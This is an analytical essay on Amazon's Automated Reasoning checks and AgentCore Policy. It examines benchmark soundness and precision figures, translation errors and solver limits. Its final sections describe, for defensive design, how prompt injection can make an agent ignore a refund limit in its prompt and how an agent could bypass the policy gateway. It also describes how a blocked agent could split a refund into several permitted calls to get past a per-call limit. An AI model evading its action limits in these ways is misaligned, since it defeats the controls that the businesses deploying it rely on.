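| Share of answers that are correct | Automated Reasoning checks: soundness rate | Automated Reasoning checks: precision | Strict LLM judge: soundness rate | Strict LLM judge: precision |
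|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.1% | 89.3% | 97.3% | 85.8% |
| 67% (the benchmark) | 99.4% | 94.4% | 98.2% | 92.4% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 99.5% | 98.2% |

If the chatbot is right half of the time, about one Valid verdict in nine is wrong. If it is right 90% of the time, about one in 76 is wrong. Most of that improvement comes from the chatbot's higher accuracy, and it brings the error rate close to the 1% that "99% accurate" suggests.

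The LLM judge also passes the 99% threshold when the chatbot is right more than about 81% of the time. It falls short of 99% on the benchmark partly because An and colleagues chose to make a third of the answers wrong.

### Amazon's reasons for the measure

An and colleagues say they prefer the soundness rate to precision because their customers, who run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day, want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. Precision instead measures how likely a Valid verdict is to be correct.

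If a company's chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day and 90% are correct, the system would approve about 18 of the 1,000 wrong answers at the benchmark's rates, and the company could decide whether that is acceptable. If only half of the answers were correct, the system would approve about 90 wrong ones. The company cannot calculate either number from the 99.4% alone. It needs the false-positive rate and an estimate of how often its chatbot is wrong.

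Anyone who acts on a Valid verdict needs to know the system's precision. An and colleagues introduce their system with the example of an airline's customer service representative deciding whether to rely on a chatbot's answer about refunds. They want the representative to be able to trust that "when it reports an answer as valid, it actually is", which describes precision. The November 2025 version defined soundness the same way, as "the probability that content classified as valid is actually valid", but An and colleagues calculated it over all decisions. Under that definition, soundness would have been 92.6%, that version's precision, not the 99.2% they reported. The 2026 version corrects the definition and adds the argument about customers.

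The paper defends the low recall by arguing that a wrong approval does far more harm than a needless rejection. A bank that wrongly tells customers they qualify for a 0% loan may have to honour the offer or face a regulator. If the system fails to approve a correct answer, the application can rewrite the answer or pass the customer to a member of staff, which the paper counts as a deferral rather than a failure.

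The strength of this argument depends on how much worse a wrong approval is than a needless deferral. On the benchmark, the strict LLM judge wrongly approved 20 more answers than Amazon's system and correctly approved 197 more. Amazon's system is therefore the better choice if a wrong approval is worse than about ten needless deferrals. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, the break-even point rises to about 44 deferrals, because there are fewer wrong answers to catch and more correct ones to defer. A wrong promise about a mortgage could easily be worse than 44 phone calls to staff, but a wrong answer about a branch's opening hours probably wouldn't be.

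An and colleagues also argue that Valid verdicts are reliable enough to reduce human review. But on the benchmark, the system approved about one answer in ten, so it would have removed at most a tenth of that work. In the example of 10,000 answers a day, it would approve about 1,360 and leave more than 8,600 for rewriting or review, including about 7,700 correct ones. At this level of recall, the system makes economic sense only if rewriting gets many more answers approved.

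### How much does the solver add?

Amazon's system had a false-positive rate of 1.8%, a third of the strict LLM judge's 5.4%. But it also approved fewer than half as many correct answers, so part of its lower false-positive rate may simply come from approving fewer answers overall. Precision, the share of Valid verdicts that were correct, is a better guide here because both checkers were tested on the same answers. Amazon's system had a precision of 94.4% and the judge 92.4%. This two-point difference could easily be due to chance, since the two checkers gave only 179 and 396 Valid verdicts respectively.

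Requiring three translations to agree reliably reduces the number of approvals, but its effect on precision is also uncertain. In the 2026 results, it reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10 and correct ones from 317 to 169, so precision rose. The November 2025 version used an earlier dataset of 522 pairs, 349 valid and 173 not. In that version, An and colleagues found that the requirement reduced wrong approvals from 22 to 13 and correct ones from 332 to 163, so precision fell slightly, from 93.8% to 92.6%.

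A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer to isolating the solver's contribution. An and colleagues gave the strict LLM judge the rules that the Policy Model Creator had extracted, without the original document or a solver. The counts show that they used the earlier 522 pairs, so a direct comparison with the November results is possible:

| Checker, on the earlier 522 pairs | Soundness rate | Precision | Recall | Wrong Valid verdicts |
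|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, all three translations agree | 99.2% | 92.6% | 15.6% | 13 of 176 |
| Strict LLM judge with the document | 98.3% | 92.1% | 29.0% | 26 of 330 |
| Strict LLM judge with the extracted rules only | 98.9% | 93.5% | 24.7% | 18 of 277 |

A language model reading the extracted rules was about as precise as the full system and approved over 50% more correct answers, though it missed the 99% threshold by three wrong approvals. This suggests that much of the benefit on the benchmark comes from turning a document into explicit rules, which a language model does, and less from the solver that applies them. The questions may also be too easy to show what a solver can do, since few people ask about anything as complicated as the park's admission credits. The solver has an advantage that these figures don't measure. It returns the rules behind each verdict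 in a form that someone else can check, while a language model judge's written reasoning can look just as convincing when it is wrong.

LLM judges are also improving. In the November version, An and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 3.7, and a single judgement with extended thinking had a false-positive rate of 15.4%. In the 2026 version, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 8.8%. The two datasets differ slightly, so the comparison is inexact, but a later judge might well come closer to 99%. Amazon's system would probably improve with better language models too, because it uses them for translation.

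LINC is the only other system in the 2026 results with a soundness rate above 99%. It was wrong in one of its 76 Valid verdicts, but it could not translate the question and answer in 696 of the 1,689 decisions, compared with 5 for Amazon's default setting. Each of these failures counts as "not Valid", so it does not lower LINC's soundness rate. An and colleagues reasonably prefer their own system, which approved more than twice as many correct answers. In November, before testing LINC, they had claimed that no existing approach could reach 99%. The 2026 version omits the claim.

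### Does human review help?

An and colleagues used Ryanair's refund policy, whose conflicting rules on denied boarding were described earlier, to test the effect of human review. They compared the automatically generated policy model with one that a person had spent several hours correcting. The 62 test items consisted of sentences copied from the policy, question-and-answer pairs written by a language model, and pairs written by three people. The researchers decided the correct verdicts by hand.

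| Policy model | Soundness rate | Precision | Recall | Wrong Valid verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 96.8% | 84.6% | 25.0% | 2 of 13 |
| After human review | 100% | 100% | 45.5% | 0 of 20 |

The automatic policy model missed Amazon's 99% target, which suggests that the benchmark result does not carry over to longer business documents without review. (Two wrong approvals among 18 items that should have been rejected is a false-positive rate of 11.1%. The paper's table gives 8.7%, which does not fit its own counts.)

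The improvement after review is encouraging, but 20 correct Valid verdicts are weak evidence that the reviewed model never errs. A system whose Valid verdicts were wrong 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting 20 right in a row. The difference between the two policy models could also be luck. If they were equally error-prone, and two of the 33 Valid verdicts were wrong, both errors would fall among the automatic model's 13 about 15% of the time.

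Another problem is that the reviewer had run some of the tests while correcting the policy. Only about a third of them, roughly 20 items, were held out, and An and colleagues do not give separate results for these. If the Valid verdicts were evenly spread, about seven came from held-out items. Even if all seven were correct, the true error rate could still be around 35%.

The rise in recall is based on more cases, since the system approved 20 of the 44 valid items after review, up from 11. Adding missing variables and exceptions would also be expected to raise recall. But after several hours of expert work on a single refund policy, the system still failed to approve more than half of the correct statements about it.

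### Revising answers until the system approves them

The main remedy An and colleagues propose for low recall is the rewriting loop. To test it, they collected policies from six businesses, had people review the policy models, and asked a language model to answer questions about the policies. The system judged only 9% of the first answers Valid. The language model then revised the rest using the system's feedback, and after three rounds 46% were Valid.

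Most of the gain came from answers that the system had called Satisfiable, where the feedback shows the model which condition is missing. Success varied a good deal with the original finding:

| Original finding | Share that became Valid within five rounds | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 83.3% | 2.40 |
| Satisfiable | 68.8% | 1.45 |
| No Translations | 40.0% | 2.33 |
| Translation Ambiguous | 24.6% | 1.71 |
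| Impossible | 0% | – |

An and colleagues conclude that when the system cannot translate an answer or finds it ambiguous, fixing the policy model, for example by adding a variable, is more effective than rewording the answer. Rewording cannot supply a variable that the policy lacks.

The loop did less well on the benchmark, where nobody had reviewed the policy models. Valid verdicts rose from 55 answers (10.5%) to 123 (23.6%) after up to ten rounds. These percentages fit the earlier set of 522 pairs, although the 2026 version of the paper describes only the later set of 563.

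In both experiments, the checker that gave the feedback also judged the revisions, so a rise in Valid verdicts does not by itself mean a rise in correct answers. Each revision gives the system another chance to approve a wrong answer. If it approves 1.8% of wrong answers, and a chatbot submits a different wrong answer each time, the chance that at least one gets through is 8.6% after five independent attempts and 16.5% after ten. The attempts in a real loop are not independent, so the actual chance could be higher or lower. Good feedback should make later answers more likely to be correct, but the loop stops at the first approval, so it also selects any wording that the translating models misread.

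The best way to find out would be to have people grade the answers that the system approved at the end. An and colleagues have such human labels only for the 14 unanswerable questions, where any approval is an error. After ten rounds of revision, Amazon's system had approved one of the 14 answers. The strict LLM judge, running its own loop, had approved nine, and three less strict checkers had approved all 14. This is good evidence that Amazon's system is less likely than the alternatives to approve a wrong answer after repeated attempts. One error in 14 is still about 7%, well above the 1.8% for single checks, though with so few questions the difference may be due to chance.

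An and colleagues also asked other checkers to grade the revised answers. They report that Amazon's system had the highest soundness rate whichever checker acted as judge, at 89.9% according to the strict LLM judge. This comparison favours systems that approve few answers. Amazon's system approved 123 of 522, so it would have scored at least 76% even if the judge had rejected every one of them, while a system that approved everything could have scored zero. The 89.9% implies that the judge rejected roughly 50 of the 123 approved answers. Those rejections are poor evidence that the answers were wrong, because the same judge had failed to approve 71% of the correct answers in the November results.

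Revised answers can also become less useful without becoming false. If an employee asks whether she can take parental leave, the reply "full-time employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible" restates the rule and is Valid no matter who asks. This is an improvement if she hasn't said how long she has worked there, but if she has, it leaves her to work out the answer herself. An and colleagues instructed the revising model to "avoid being overly specific", which may encourage such replies. They did not measure how many approved answers still answered the question.

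## How can an answer be proved valid and still be wrong?

When Automated Reasoning checks return Valid, the solver has proved that the conclusion C follows from the policy model M and the premises P (M ∧ P ⊨ C). *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala et al., 2026), an AWS article for start-ups, claims that automated reasoning "never asserts something it cannot prove". That is true of the formula, but a customer wants to know whether the chatbot's answer is true. In Amazon's benchmark, ten of the 179 Valid verdicts were wrong, presumably without any mistake in the solver's logic.

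A proof guarantees a true answer only if four other conditions hold:

- The document contains the rules that are actually in force.
- The policy model means the same as the document.
- The premises are true of the person asking.
- The translated conclusion means the same as the chatbot's answer.

The solver assumes all four, so its proof looks the same whether or not they hold. Buliani and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that verification is provably correct "once the translation is correct". They also write that over 99% of the answers flagged as Valid on the benchmark were correct, but An and colleagues published a figure of 94.4%.

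Byron Cook described the limits more fully in *Three challenges in machine-based reasoning*, an Amazon Science essay written for the product's general release. The challenges are translating ordinary language into logic, defining what is true when rules change or conflict, and reaching a definite answer even when the rules are clear. Only the third concerns the solver, and Cook expects work on all three to take years.

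### The denied-boarding case

In the draft policy model of Ryanair's refund rules, the first rule refused a refund to anyone who missed a flight that operated, and the second granted one to anyone the airline denied boarding. An and colleagues found the conflict because a test question mentioned both a missed flight that operated and denied boarding.

A real passenger may give fewer details. Suppose the airline overbooks a flight and turns her away at the gate, but she writes only that the flight left without her and that she wants a refund. The chatbot says no. The premises are now only that the flight operated and that she did not travel. The first rule is enough to prove the chatbot's answer, so the finding is Valid, although the airline owes her a refund.

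To correct the draft, a reviewer would add the exception to the first rule:

(didFlightOperate and not didPassengerTravel and flightDisruptionReason ≠ DENIED_BOARDING) → not isRefundEligible

The real policy lists further exceptions, which would need the same treatment. The table shows the findings for this passenger under the draft, a version without the denied-boarding rule, and the corrected version. In every row, the true answer is that she can have a refund.

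| What she mentions | Chatbot's answer | Draft rules | Denied-boarding rule missing | Corrected rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed flight, denied boarding | Yes | Impossible | Invalid | Valid |
| Missed flight, denied boarding | No | Impossible | **Valid** | Invalid |
| Missed flight only | Yes | Invalid | Invalid | Satisfiable |
| Missed flight only | No | **Valid** | **Valid** | Satisfiable |

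With the corrected rules, the chatbot's "no" to the shorter question becomes Satisfiable. The two scenarios that come with this finding would differ in the reason for the disruption, so the chatbot could ask her what caused it.

The draft rules can also validate a claim about what happened at the gate, which no refund policy could establish. If she missed an operating flight, the first rule makes her ineligible for a refund. The second rule makes everyone who was denied boarding eligible, so the rules imply that she was not denied boarding. A chatbot that told her "the airline did not deny you boarding" would therefore receive a Valid verdict.

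The version without the denied-boarding rule is worse because it contains no contradiction. Even if she explains exactly what happened, the solver proves that she gets nothing. An and colleagues report that exceptions in a different section of the document were a recurring cause of Impossible findings. Those findings can expose an exception only if the language model has turned it into a rule. If the model skipped the exception, someone has to notice the omission by reading the document or by writing a test whose expected answer depends on the exception.

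### From the rules in force to the policy model

A policy model can represent its source document perfectly and still be out of date. Cook's example is the US government's per-diem rates, the daily travel allowances for its employees, which change every year. AWS tells customers to save an immutable version of a tested policy before deploying it, so when the rates change, the solver will keep proving answers valid if they give last year's allowance, until somebody updates the policy and deploys it again.

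Rules also depend on place. According to Cook, wearing earphones while driving is illegal in Alaska and legal in Texas, while Florida allows only one earphone. If a company builds a policy model from Florida's rules and leaves out a variable for the state, a driver in Alaska who asks whether they may wear one earphone could receive a "yes" with a valid proof.

Some documents contradict themselves, and a faithful translation would reproduce the conflict. Cook's example is the UK's copyright act of 1988, which, he argues, defines protected works as an author's intellectual creation but also protects works that involve no human creativity. The solver can detect the conflict, but a lawyer or a court has to resolve it.

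Ambiguity is harder to detect because a translation can settle on one reading without establishing that it is the right one. Ryanair's policy offers a possible refund for departures delayed by at least five hours. As An and colleagues point out, it's unclear whether this covers passengers who waited and took the flight anyway. The Policy Model Creator still has to write a rule. If that rule omits the condition that the passenger did not travel, the system will return Valid for an answer telling someone who took the delayed flight that they can get a refund. The three language models that translate the chatbot's answer cannot detect this error, because they translate into variables whose rules are already fixed. The tax rule in the park example had the same problem.

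Wrongly splitting one concept into two variables has different effects from wrongly merging two concepts into one. After a split, rules that use one variable no longer connect to rules that use the other. The solver can then prove less, so correct answers usually become Satisfiable. Splitting cannot let the solver prove a claim that the properly connected rules don't entail, but it can hide a contradiction that would have produced an Impossible finding.

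Merging two different concepts is more dangerous. Suppose a company requires 12 months in an employee's current post before a transfer, and the program merges "months in post" with "months of service". Someone with 30 months' service who changed posts last month would then qualify, and the proof would cite a real company rule. The phrases are so similar that a comparison of embeddings might well group them. *ABDA-NL* (2026), which presents a tool for building formal arguments from English, reports that two runs on the same request can differ in this way, with one reusing an existing proposition and the other adding a new one.

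### From the conversation to the claim

The checks test whether an answer follows from its premises, not whether the premises are true. An employee who has worked for three months but claims 18 will get a Valid answer about parental leave. The checks return Impossible only when premises conflict with the rules or with each other, as with a negative length of service. A company could reduce the problem by taking facts such as length of service from its personnel records and including them in the text it sends for checking.

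A false premise can also come from the chatbot. An and colleagues illustrate translation with the sentence "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park." The first half becomes a premise and the second half the conclusion. If the visitor has said she has $20, the premises contradict each other and the solver will detect this. If she has never mentioned money, nothing conflicts, and the answer is Valid even though the chatbot made up the $50. This is a serious gap in a tool against hallucinations, because the solver does not check the invented fact.

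According to AWS's user guide, the checks validate exactly the text they receive, so if someone has tampered with that text, the verdict applies to the altered version.

A translation can also lose a detail if the policy model has no variable for it. The user guide gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to hand in homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether it is genuine, the translation drops the word "fake", and the solver may find the claim Valid.

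When missing vocabulary prevents translation altogether, the No Translations finding at least warns the developer. The same difficulty occurs outside Amazon. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which translates English into a logic for describing sequences of events, identifies a lack of basic propositions as the main limitation when it formalises driving law.

### When three language models agree

Comparing three translations works well when the language models interpret an unclear statement differently. In an example from Cook's essay, a benefit requires an employment contract for at least 20% of full-time hours. An employee says she spends 20% of her time at work, except for a period last year when she was looking after a relative. She could be describing her contract or how she divides her week. If the translations differ, the solver detects the disagreement and the application can ask her about the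 contract.

If all three models misread a claim in the same way, the confidence score is still 3/3. How often this happens depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose each model misreads 10% of claims. If the errors are independent, all three will be wrong together on only 0.1% of claims, and even then their readings may differ. But if half of each model's errors come from wording that misleads all three in the same way, they will agree on a wrong reading for about 5% of claims. Adding a fourth or fifth model with the same weakness would barely reduce that figure.

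Amazon's benchmark suggests that errors do overlap. With one translation, the system approved 4.8% of the wrong answers. If those errors had been independent, requiring three translations to agree would have left almost no wrong approvals, but it left ten. Some of these may come from mistakes in the policy model, which all three translations share, so the result doesn't show how often the translators themselves make the same mistake.

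Buliani and colleagues describe how AWS tries to vary the translations by using several language models at different "temperatures", a setting that controls how random the output is. That should help with random slips, but not much with a misreading that the models learned from similar training text. Buliani and colleagues also point out that a language model at temperature zero can give the same wrong answer every time, so consistency is not evidence of correctness.

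In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) provide some evidence on shared weaknesses from a related task. They built a set of 2,000 long English sentences, each paired with a formula. Half of the formulas were correct, and half contained one deliberate error, such as a missing negation or a reversed "if-then". Three small language models from different developers judged whether each formula matched its sentence. Their majority vote accepted 99.9% of the correct formulas but rejected only 26.8% of the wrong ones. The best single judge rejected 49.9% of the wrong ones.

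The experiment is an imperfect comparison with Amazon's system, where language models write their own translations instead of judging someone else's. Writing them is probably a better way to expose disagreement. Amazon also requires unanimity by default, and under that rule the three judges would have rejected at least the 49.9% that the best one rejected alone. Even so, the experiment shows that models from different companies can miss the same errors often enough to make a vote misleading.

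### How often do translations go wrong?

Clark and Katz also had the three models translate sentences themselves, into a logic that includes "every" and "some". On three established test sets, between 66.1% and 73.6% of the translations matched the reference formula. On the researchers' own, harder set, only 23.1% did. Of the 3,000 translations of those harder sentences, 692 matched the reference and 1,288 were malformed, which a program can easily detect. The other 1,020 did not match the reference but were well formed, so a solver would accept them.

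They then passed translations to a reasoning program to see how many final answers would be wrong. The program answered 87.2% of questions correctly on ProofWriter, 88.9% on RuleTaker and 98.8% on PrOntoQA. These figures use the best of the three models for each test set and count only questions for which every sentence had a usable translation. About one ProofWriter answer in eight was therefore wrong, even though the program applied its rules mechanically. This is the most direct outside measurement of how often a correct deduction from a bad translation gives a false result.

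These were small models, chosen because they are cheap to run, and larger ones should do better. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5 Nano, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each model translated a whole problem into logic, and a theorem prover worked out the answer. Average accuracy was 100% on PrOntoQA and 97.2% on ProofWriter, but 77.5% on FOLIO, a set written by experts, and 71.5% on the hard part of ProverQA, where problems take six to nine steps. The errors include translations that the prover could not run, so these figures don't measure how often a mistranslation goes unnoticed. They suggest that newer models handle simple, regular sentences almost without error but still have trouble with more varied English or longer problems.

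None of these experiments tested Amazon's product, which could be more or less prone to errors. Its logic has no "every" or "some", which removes a common source of errors, and people can correct its policy models. But refund policies and staff handbooks contain cross-references and unstated assumptions that short test problems usually lack.

The reference translations are not entirely reliable either. *NeuroSTAR* removed 48.43% of the data from existing benchmarks after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. Clark and Katz cite human audits in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate translation. For example, "Every student read a book" could mean that they all read the same book or that each read a book, not necessarily the same one. Some of the apparent errors in these studies are therefore defensible readings. But a defensible reading of a company's policy is still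 wrong if the company meant something else.

### Can a program check the translation?

Clark and Katz use a program called FOL-Proof as the judge instead of a language model. It analyses each sentence with linguists' hand-written grammar of English and derives a formula for each reading the grammar allows. A solver then checks whether the language model's translation is equivalent to any of these formulas. FOL-Proof gives no verdict if the search is incomplete or the grammar analysis contains something it can't convert.

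FOL-Proof judged all 2,000 sentence-formula pairs correctly. When the reasoning program used only translations that FOL-Proof had certified, every answer it gave on the three established sets was right. But the program couldn't answer a problem if even one sentence was uncertified, so it answered only 25.5% of the questions on ProofWriter, 70.2% on RuleTaker and 56.7% on PrOntoQA. As with Amazon's checks, greater reliability meant fewer answers.

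Those results may not carry over to business documents. Clark and Katz used a language model to help write conversion rules for each type of test and tried them on benchmark cases, so the program was already adapted to the style of sentence in the tests. The program also can't do arithmetic, which a rule about 12 months' service or a 40% discount would need. It accepts any reading the grammar permits, including some that few people would intend. In a few cases it certified a sentence like "some employee is not eligible" as meaning that no employee is eligible.

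Other methods still depend on language models for part of the check. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a language model's written reasoning by translating each step twice, once directly and once after restating it more strictly. If the two versions conflict, or if an apparent error disappears after a small rewording that fits the text, it attributes the problem to translation. This can catch unstable translations, but, as with Amazon's comparison, the versions may share the same misreading. *ABDA-NL* uses a language model to review each proposed formula against the original request, and shows the user any problems the model flags without blocking the formula.

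Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, reward a translation model during training when its output passes formal verification, and use the same verification to filter translations afterwards. Their system first turns English into an intermediate form, then converts that form into logic by a method that preserves its structure. The conversion into logic is reliable by construction, but the first step still depends on a trained model to translate the English correctly.

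Canoğlu and Qara instead ask a language model for a proof in small steps, translate and check each step separately, and discard any that fail. One bad sentence then no longer ruins the whole problem, and average accuracy rose to 88.4% on FOLIO and 78.8% on ProverQA. They caution that the prover's certification of a step holds only for its generated translation. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) similarly states that its method for checking computer programs is not end-to-end formal verification, because nobody has formally confirmed all the translations. AWS's marketing would be more accurate with the same qualification.

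### When the solver has no answer

Even with a perfect translation, the solver may not reach a verdict. Cook gives the example of a set of rules and a question that together need only 500 true-or-false values. These have 2⁵⁰⁰ possible combinations, far too many to check one at a time. Modern solvers can often rule out enormous groups of combinations at once, but no known method is fast for every problem. With only true-or-false values, a solver would always finish eventually, but it might take longer than the customer is willing to wait.

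Whole-number arithmetic is harder in principle. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that the following problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve it in every case: given an equation built from whole numbers by addition and multiplication, determine whether it has a whole-number solution. A program can search for a solution and will find one if it exists, but if there is none, the search may never end. Even a single equation can be very difficult. Mathematicians searched for decades for three whole numbers whose cubes add up to 42, and the numbers they found in 2019 have 17 digits each.

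Amazon's policy models allow whole-number variables and multiplication, so a customer could write that equation as a rule. Ordinary policies rarely contain arithmetic that difficult. Taking 75% of an admission fee multiplies a variable by a fixed number, which solvers handle well. In a mortgage example from Buliani and colleagues, a rule divides the down payment by the purchase price. This would be difficult if both amounts were unknown, but once the customer mentions $30,000 and $350,000, the solver only has to calculate 8.57%. Trouble is more likely when a question leaves several quantities unspecified, or when the solver looks for test cases across a whole policy.

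Cook gives a more playful example, a tax rule that sets the rate at 30% if every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and at 40% otherwise. Nobody knows whether that statement, Goldbach's conjecture, is true. A solver could prove that the rate is either 30% or 40% without being able to determine which. He also imagines a rule that grants access if and only if Automated Reasoning checks return the answer that access is not allowed. Giving either answer would make it false, so the best response is "Unknown".

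Cook connects these cases with Kurt Gödel's 1931 work, which showed that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic must leave some statements neither proved nor disproved. He writes that Amazon chose consistency over completeness. AWS says that too many interacting rules can cause a check to fail, as can difficult arithmetic. A correct answer can then go unapproved, but running out of time does not make the solver approve a wrong one.

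## What changes when the rules govern an agent's actions instead of its words?

An agent acts by sending tool calls, and a tool call already has a fixed structure. To give a customer money back, an agent sends the name of a function and a value for each of its inputs, such as:

`issueRefund(customer = "C-1042", amount = 450)`

A program can compare 450 with a limit of 500 without interpreting any English. Automated Reasoning checks need three language models to translate every chatbot answer, but an agent's calls need no translation while it is running. Language models still help translate the company's rules before the agent starts work, so people have time to check the translation. Each correction they make applies to every later call.

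### How a rule reaches the agent

AgentCore Policy, Amazon's first product for controlling actions, sits between an agent and its tools. David Richardson, AWS's vice president for AgentCore, gave VentureBeat the example of a customer service agent that may grant refunds of up to $100 and has to pass anything larger to a person. A developer could put the same limit in the agent's prompt, but prompt injection in a customer's message might make the model ignore it. Richardson said AWS put the check outside the agent for this reason. The check refuses a $5,000 refund regardless of why the agent requested it.

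The check happens at AgentCore Gateway, which Amazon's *AWS announces new innovations for building AI agents* describes as a secure way for agents to find and use tools. The check can stop only the calls that pass through the gateway. If a developer also gives the agent a password for the payment system and a way to run code, the agent could issue a refund without using the gateway.

AWS Greenlight also helps teams write and check the rules. According to Help Net Security, it starts by denying the agent every tool and network destination, and the team responsible for the agent decides which connections to open. A language model drafts rules from material the team chooses, such as written procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning then looks for conflicting rules and for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Millward (2026), in *AWS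 Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, adds that it looks for risky combinations of access. For example, an agent that may read customer records and email any address could send the records to a stranger, though neither permission looks dangerous by itself.

Before accepting a rule, the team can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block. This should expose a rule that is too strict, because it will block calls the company wanted. A rule that is too lax is harder to notice this way, because the calls it wrongly allows are not among those blocked. Once the team approves the rules, Greenlight deploys them to AgentCore Gateway or to Strands Box, a sandbox that confines what an agent can do on a computer. The team can later supply records of the agent's activity, and Greenlight proposes changes for people to approve.

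Some of the draft rules come from behaviour instead of documents. According to ITWeb, Garman told the launch audience that Greenlight infers rules from agents' past actions and so catches details that nobody wrote down. That could save a great deal of work, but past actions may differ from what the company wants. If employees have always approved refunds without looking up the customer's earlier ones, a rule inferred from their decisions will probably omit that check too.

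People must also decide how to resolve contradictions between rules. Bice told Computertrends that Greenlight can reveal where legal and finance departments' requirements may conflict, but it can't settle the conflict for them. He declined to estimate how long a company would need to turn its policies into rules, although Amazon's announcement mentions minutes or hours. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *A 'Doctor Strange' moment for AI?* that Bice's aim for the product is "no PhD required". Two days after the launch, Millward reported that Garman had told AWS's partner firms that customers "need your help" to put the new tools into practice. Bice and Garman may both be right, since a manager who can draft a rule without knowing formal logic may still need weeks to get three departments to agree on it.

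### Cedar, the language of the rules

AgentCore Policy expresses its rules in Cedar, AWS's open-source language for access rules. A rule that permits refunds under $500 could look like this, if the tool takes amounts in whole dollars:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issueRefund", resource)
when { context.amount < 500 };
```

The "principal" is whoever makes the request, here the agent or the user it works for, and the "context" holds further details such as the amount. Like AWS's older access policies, Cedar allows a request only if a `permit` rule applies to it and no `forbid` rule does.

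Because a `forbid` rule always takes precedence, Cedar never produces the kind of contradiction that An and colleagues found in their draft of Ryanair's refund policy. But if someone wrote that draft in Cedar, a passenger whom the airline had denied boarding would get no refund for a flight that operated, and the engine would not report the conflict. Automated Reasoning checks would at least have returned Impossible. With Cedar, someone has to look for the overlap in advance. A solver can find it, but a person still has to judge each overlap, because Cedar uses `forbid` rules to express exceptions and many overlaps are deliberate.

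Cedar's developers designed the language so that they could prove how it behaves. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (*Cedar*, 2024) modeled the language in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved that Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, that a `forbid` rule overrides every `permit` rule, and that the order of the rules makes no difference.

These theorems are about the Lean model. The engine that decides requests in practice is a separate program, written in Rust for speed. *How We Built Cedar*, by Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), describes how the team checks that the two agree. A test program generates random rules and requests, runs them through both versions, and reports any difference. Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, and random testing exposed another 21. The evidence that the engine matches the proved model therefore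 comes from testing, though from far more of it than most software gets.

If a Cedar rule causes an error, for instance by comparing a number with a piece of text, the engine ignores that rule. Ignoring a `permit` rule can only lead to a refusal, but ignoring a `forbid` rule can let a dangerous request through. Cedar therefore has a validator, which checks the rules against a schema that describes the form of requests. The developers also proved that rules passing the validator cannot cause most kinds of error. The exceptions include arithmetic whose result is too large for Cedar's 64-bit whole numbers.

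Cedar's analysis tools use a solver to examine a company's rules, much as Zelkova does for access policies. If an employee changes `< 500` to `<= 500`, the solver can compare the two versions and find that they differ on a refund of exactly $500. It can also show that a rule never has any effect, or that a new set of rules allows nothing the old set denied. Cutler and colleagues left loops and other features out of Cedar so that the formulas the solver checks would match the rules exactly. Any difference the solver reports is therefore real, and if it proves that there is no difference, the proof covers every request that fits the schema.

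None of this has to happen while a customer waits. When a refund request arrives, it includes the amount, so the engine only has to check whether that is below 500, which is ordinary arithmetic. In InfoCom's *Shawn Bice, VP of AI Services AWS* (2026), Bice says that automated reasoning does not slow agents down significantly. That is easy to believe for rules like these, but the checks on chatbot answers take 5 to 15 seconds.

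### Two refunds of $450

Suppose a company deploys the refund rule above, and no other rule permits refunds. A solver can search for an allowed refund call of $500 or more. It finds none, which proves that no single refund the agent issues through this tool can reach $500.

On Monday a customer complains about a late delivery, and the agent refunds $450. On Thursday she complains about a damaged item from the same order, and the agent refunds another $450. Each call is below the limit, so the engine allows both and she receives $900. The proof is still correct, but it covers each call separately, not the total for one customer. If refunds are in whole dollars, an agent could pay one customer up to $499,000 over 1,000 permitted calls.

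Whether this is a mistake depends on what the company meant. If the customer had two separate complaints, $900 may be fair. But if the handbook reads "customers may receive refunds under $500", a language model could easily translate it as a limit on each call, since the request contains only that call's amount. A manager reading the Cedar rule would see the familiar 500 and might approve it.

The agent might also split a payment on purpose. VentureBeat describes AgentCore Policy as redirecting a blocked agent to reconsider its reasoning. Even without malicious intent, an agent blocked from refunding $900 could reasonably try a smaller amount and then issue the rest in a second call.

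To limit the total, the rule needs to know how much the customer has already received. Call this amount T. The new condition is:

amount > 0 and T + amount < 500

T starts at 0. If T is below 500 before a call and the rule allows the call, then the new total, T + amount, is also below 500. The total therefore stays below 500 after any number of calls. This proof by induction covers sequences of calls, which the original proof did not.

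Requiring a positive amount closes another gap. The original rule allows a refund of −$450, because −450 is less than 500. If the payment system accepted negative refunds, the agent could use one to charge the customer, which would also reduce T and make room for further refunds. A person testing the rule might never think of a negative refund, but a solver searching for allowed amounts outside the range from $0 to $500 would find one.

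The new proof has its own assumption, which is that T is right. The table shows what happens to the two refunds under each arrangement.

| Rule and circumstances | First refund of $450 | Second refund of $450 | Customer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on each call | Allowed | Allowed | $900 |
| Limit on the total | Allowed | Blocked, since the total would be $900 | $450 |
| Limit on the total, but both calls arrive before T changes | Allowed | Allowed | $900 |
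| Limit on the total, but the customer has two accounts | Allowed | Allowed | $900 |

Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so another program has to supply T with each call. If the agent fills in T itself, it can mistakenly enter 0 every time. T should come from the payment records, and the payment system has to process each customer's refunds one at a time or reserve the money before it approves a call. Somebody must also decide whether T covers a month, a year or a lifetime, which the original sentence in the handbook may well have left open.

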